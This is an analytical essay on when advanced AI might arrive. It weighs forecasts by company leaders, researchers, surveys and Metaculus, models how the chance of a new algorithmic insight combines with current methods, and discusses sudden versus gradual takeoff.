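Estimates of when somebody will find a new idea have to come from human judgement. Researchers' judgements differ widely, partly because many don't think AI needs a new idea. Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that over 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superhuman ability.

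### Predictions from the leading companies

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that also covers AI forecasts, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said around then that AGI was probably three to five years away. Amodei thought it quite likely that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" would exist within two or three years.

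OpenAI and Anthropic have not become more cautious since. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI." In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028.

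These people see results that their companies haven't published, but they also raise money from investors who have to believe that the current approach works. They don't all mean the same thing by AGI either. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Astra AGI, although he had already said in March that AGI existed. OpenAI's own chief scientist said in his post on Astra that there was still some way to go.

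### Researchers who think something is missing

Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". His main reason, which he gave to Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*), is that models generalize far worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He thinks today's models resemble the first student, though the second will probably have the better career.

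Sutskever also thinks that reinforcement learning wastes computation. A model may reason for thousands of steps and then learn only whether its final answer was right. A value function, which estimates how well things are going along the way, would let it learn sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece can recognize the mistake before the game ends. But he doesn't regard this as the missing idea, because a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in "5 to 20" years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He said this before Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which weaken his case about generalization.

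LeCun still rejects language models, and told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But the policy researcher Helen Toner, cited by 80,000 Hours, has observed that sceptics such as LeCun, who used to think that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, now expect it in about ten years. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar figure in an interview with Patel titled *AGI is still a decade away*, and said continual learning was one of the things missing. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models are a dead end, because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

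Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years", or about 2030 to 2050, and he left the estimate unchanged when he added a note to his essay in July 2026. He thinks five years could be enough because large language models went from not existing at the start of 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. A new method could develop even faster, since the data centres and trained engineers already exist. Based on the state of the research he follows, he doubts it will take less than five years, but he doesn't rule anything out.

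Others think that many ideas are missing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi argues that a strong mind needs a large collection of algorithmic ideas. In his view, evolution found them through a long search with detailed feedback, and people have so far found only a few. He challenges the inference that because AI systems keep mastering new tasks, they will soon master truly creative ones.

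Demski puts the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50 percent. He points out that AI companies have changed their methods twice when the old ones reached their limits, by training models on human feedback in 2022 and on checkable problems in 2024. If each change reveals another weakness, the companies can fix that too, because their researchers can keep trying. They also don't have to fix everything themselves, since models that are good enough at AI research could help with the rest. Demski admits that his median estimate has swung between a few years and several decades away, depending on whom he had talked to most recently. If other experts are similarly influenced by their colleagues, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

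### Laboratories looking for a different method

Investors have begun to fund alternatives. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories, which were founded over two years and raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. The total overstates investment in the search for a new algorithm, because not all of these laboratories are looking for one. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, says it wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement, and its first product helps people customize existing models.

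Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sutskever told Patel that SSI's technical approach distinguishes it from other companies, but he described that approach only as some promising ideas about how to make systems generalize reliably. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is trying to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, and plan.

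SSI now also wants more computation. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in it after getting rare access to its secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Sutskever said he had research worth scaling, and the deal should increase SSI's training capacity tenfold. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim that the first model was days away, and speculation that the model could update its own weights while reading a document. That would address continual learning, but the report relied mostly on unnamed experts and a social media post. SSI had not published a demonstration that would let outsiders judge its method.

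### Surveys and forecasting platforms

For a 2025 report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76 percent said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach, so someone who regarded reasoning models as a new one could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI within a few years.

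In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a larger sample, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's survey of the year before. When they were asked about the full automation of all occupations, the median was 2116, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, adds that rephrasing the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

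The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median probability of 80 percent that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without the condition, but the experts gave AGI only about a 40 percent chance by then (half of 80 percent). The institute also says that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

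Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and update them continuously. Its forecast for the first general AI system, which also has to control a robot, was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. 80,000 Hours attributes the delay to two disappointments. Training on mathematics and code didn't make models much better at messier tasks such as organizing an event. And much of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking time, which companies couldn't keep multiplying without far more chips. Then, in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at long programming tasks, and forecasts moved earlier again. By late July the Metaculus date was October 2032, only 15 months later than at the start of 2025.

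No survey can measure how close researchers are to an idea nobody has had yet. Most of those surveyed by the AAAI seem to have expected AGI to need something new, but the figures don't show when anyone would find it. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can check how accurate AGI forecasters are, because none of the main questions has an answer yet. A survey could at least separate the two routes by asking how likely known methods are to succeed by a given year, and then how likely a replacement is if they don't.

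### Combining the two routes

A short formula can combine those two answers. Let *t* be the number of years from now and F the probability that current methods succeed within that time. Let *h* be the annual rate at which somebody finds an insight that makes current methods unnecessary. The chance that *t* years pass without the insight is e^(−ht). If the two routes are independent and the insight takes effect immediately, then

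P(advanced AI within t years) = 1 − (1 − F) × e^(−ht)

The table applies this to the nine years until 2035. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance that current methods succeed by 2035 | Total if h = 0 | Total if h = 3% | Total if h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 27% | 61% |
| 30% | 30% | 47% | 72% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% |

The possibility of a shortcut changes the forecast most for people who doubt current methods. At a rate of 10 percent a year, it adds 56 percentage points in the first row but only 24 in the last.

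If someone's forecast for current methods stays the same, the possibility of a shortcut can only bring their expected date forward. But people who believe in an undiscovered algorithm often do so because they think current methods will fail. Byrnes gives current methods almost no chance of success, so he expects advanced AI later than Altman or Clark does, although he expects it to need far less computation.

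The rate of discovery doesn't have to be constant. If we read Byrnes's "probably 5 to 25 years" as a 10 percent chance of less than five years and a 10 percent chance of more than 25, the rate is about 2 percent a year for the first five years and about 11 percent a year after that. On this reading, he expects researchers to get closer to the idea over time.

Uncertainty about *h* also matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that no such insight exists, and that if one does, it would be found at a rate of 10 percent a year. Using the average rate of 5 percent, with F at 30 percent, would give a total of 55 percent by 2035. The correct total is 51 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that there is nothing to find, however long people look. The difference grows with time. After 50 years, a steady rate of 5 percent implies an 8 percent chance that nobody has found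 the insight, whereas the forecaster's beliefs imply a chance of just over 50 percent.

### When one route affects the other

The two routes probably aren't independent. If current methods improve quickly, AI systems may help researchers find the missing idea, which raises *h* in the same cases where F is high. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools, like programming software, rather than discover the new method themselves. Companies that plan to automate research expect much more from them.

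A stall in current methods could raise or lower the rate. Sutskever says companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, whereas nobody knows in advance what research will produce. If scaling stopped producing returns, some money and talent might move to new ideas, as has begun to happen with SSI, but investors might also withdraw from AI altogether. 80,000 Hours warns that if AI's inputs keep growing at current rates, by about 2032 it will already use a large share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff, and the next model might cost a trillion dollars. Investors who had seen no great success by then could refuse to fund it, and laboratories with new methods might lose their funding too.

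An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods will do well, which means a 60 percent chance of success by 2035, and otherwise they have no chance. The rate of insight is equally likely to be 10 percent a year or zero. The total probability by 2035 depends on how these two uncertainties are related:

| Relation between the routes | Total by 2035 |
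|---|---|
| The insight is possible only if current methods do well | 42% |
| No relation | 51% |
| The insight is possible only if current methods do badly | 60% |

Having two routes helps more in the last case, where one works if the other fails, than in the first, where they succeed or fail together.

An insight may also need years of engineering before it produces anything useful. If that takes *d* years, only insights in the first *t* − *d* years count, and the exponent becomes −h(t − d). With F at 30 percent and *h* at 10 percent, a two-year delay lowers the total for 2035 from 72 to 65 percent, and a five-year delay lowers it to 53 percent. Competitors could shorten the delay. Sutskever thinks other companies wouldn't learn how to copy one company's success, but would learn that something different was possible and start looking for it.

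### Estimating the rate from past insights

The Median Group, a small research organization, used the history of AI to estimate the rate of discovery rather than guessing it. It compiled a dated list of important past insights and used their pace to estimate when researchers would have enough for AGI. The hard part of this method is deciding how many insights AGI requires.

One simple assumption is that each doubling of the total has an even chance of being enough. If researchers have had *n* insights so far, the chance that *k* more will complete the set is then

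k / (n + k)

Suppose the list has 100 entries and grows by two a year (both numbers are invented). The chance of completing it is about 2 percent in the first year and 18/118, or 15 percent, over nine years. The chance reaches 50 percent only after 50 years.

It doesn't matter whether a historian counts the transformer as one insight or as five if they count older work the same way, because *n* and *k* then grow together. But historians usually know recent work in more detail, and if that makes them count four insights a year instead of two, the nine-year probability rises from 15 to 26 percent. The method also treats all insights as equally important. This fits Tsvi's view that a strong mind needs many ideas better than Byrnes's view that one simple core is missing, because a list of past discoveries can't show that the next one will be decisive.

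### Sudden or gradual arrival

A shortcut could also change how much warning people get. Byrnes thinks that once his algorithm does anything impressive, it will need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to become far better than people at almost everything. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, estimates millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years. He can imagine the whole step happening in a single training run, in which case the new kind of AI might become superhuman before it went on sale.

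His reason is that language models became useful early by imitating people. A system that has to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive until it could understand language and do serious intellectual work, and by then the hard part would be over. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting that kind of program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it superhuman took little more.

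Many people expect a sudden arrival for a different reason, which Byrnes explains with a formula from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

*AI 2027* assumes that improving AI is hard and getting harder, but that AI systems increase the research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes thinks that improving AI will be easy once someone has the right algorithm, so the change would be fast even if people did all the work.

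Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of gradual change. He expects the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles within one year, so AI would visibly transform the world before it became overwhelmingly powerful. On this view, someone will build a worse version of any new method first, and people will use it.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay applies this reasoning to his algorithm. Developers could get useful results sooner by combining an early version with language models, or by training it to imitate people more than a brain does. The commenter also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Even with AlphaZero's method, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play probably took 30 to 300 times more computation.

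Byrnes replies that change would be gradual only if some bottleneck let a method look impressive but kept it from becoming superhuman, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that developers who got stuck could look for tricks in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. The commenter suggests that the bottleneck could be the inefficiency of early versions. This could take years to remove if they needed a thousand times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime to match the best experts.

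Which of these accounts is right could depend on how much spare computation exists at the time of the discovery. The commenter expects that when AI systems match the best people, each tenfold increase in computation will add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. Reaching three standard deviations beyond the best person would therefore take about 300 times more computation. If the first successful version ran on ten chips, as Byrnes thinks it might, a company with 100,000 chips could supply that increase at once, provided the training could be spread across them. If the first version needed the largest cluster in the world, and the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the same increase would take four or five years unless the algorithm itself improved.
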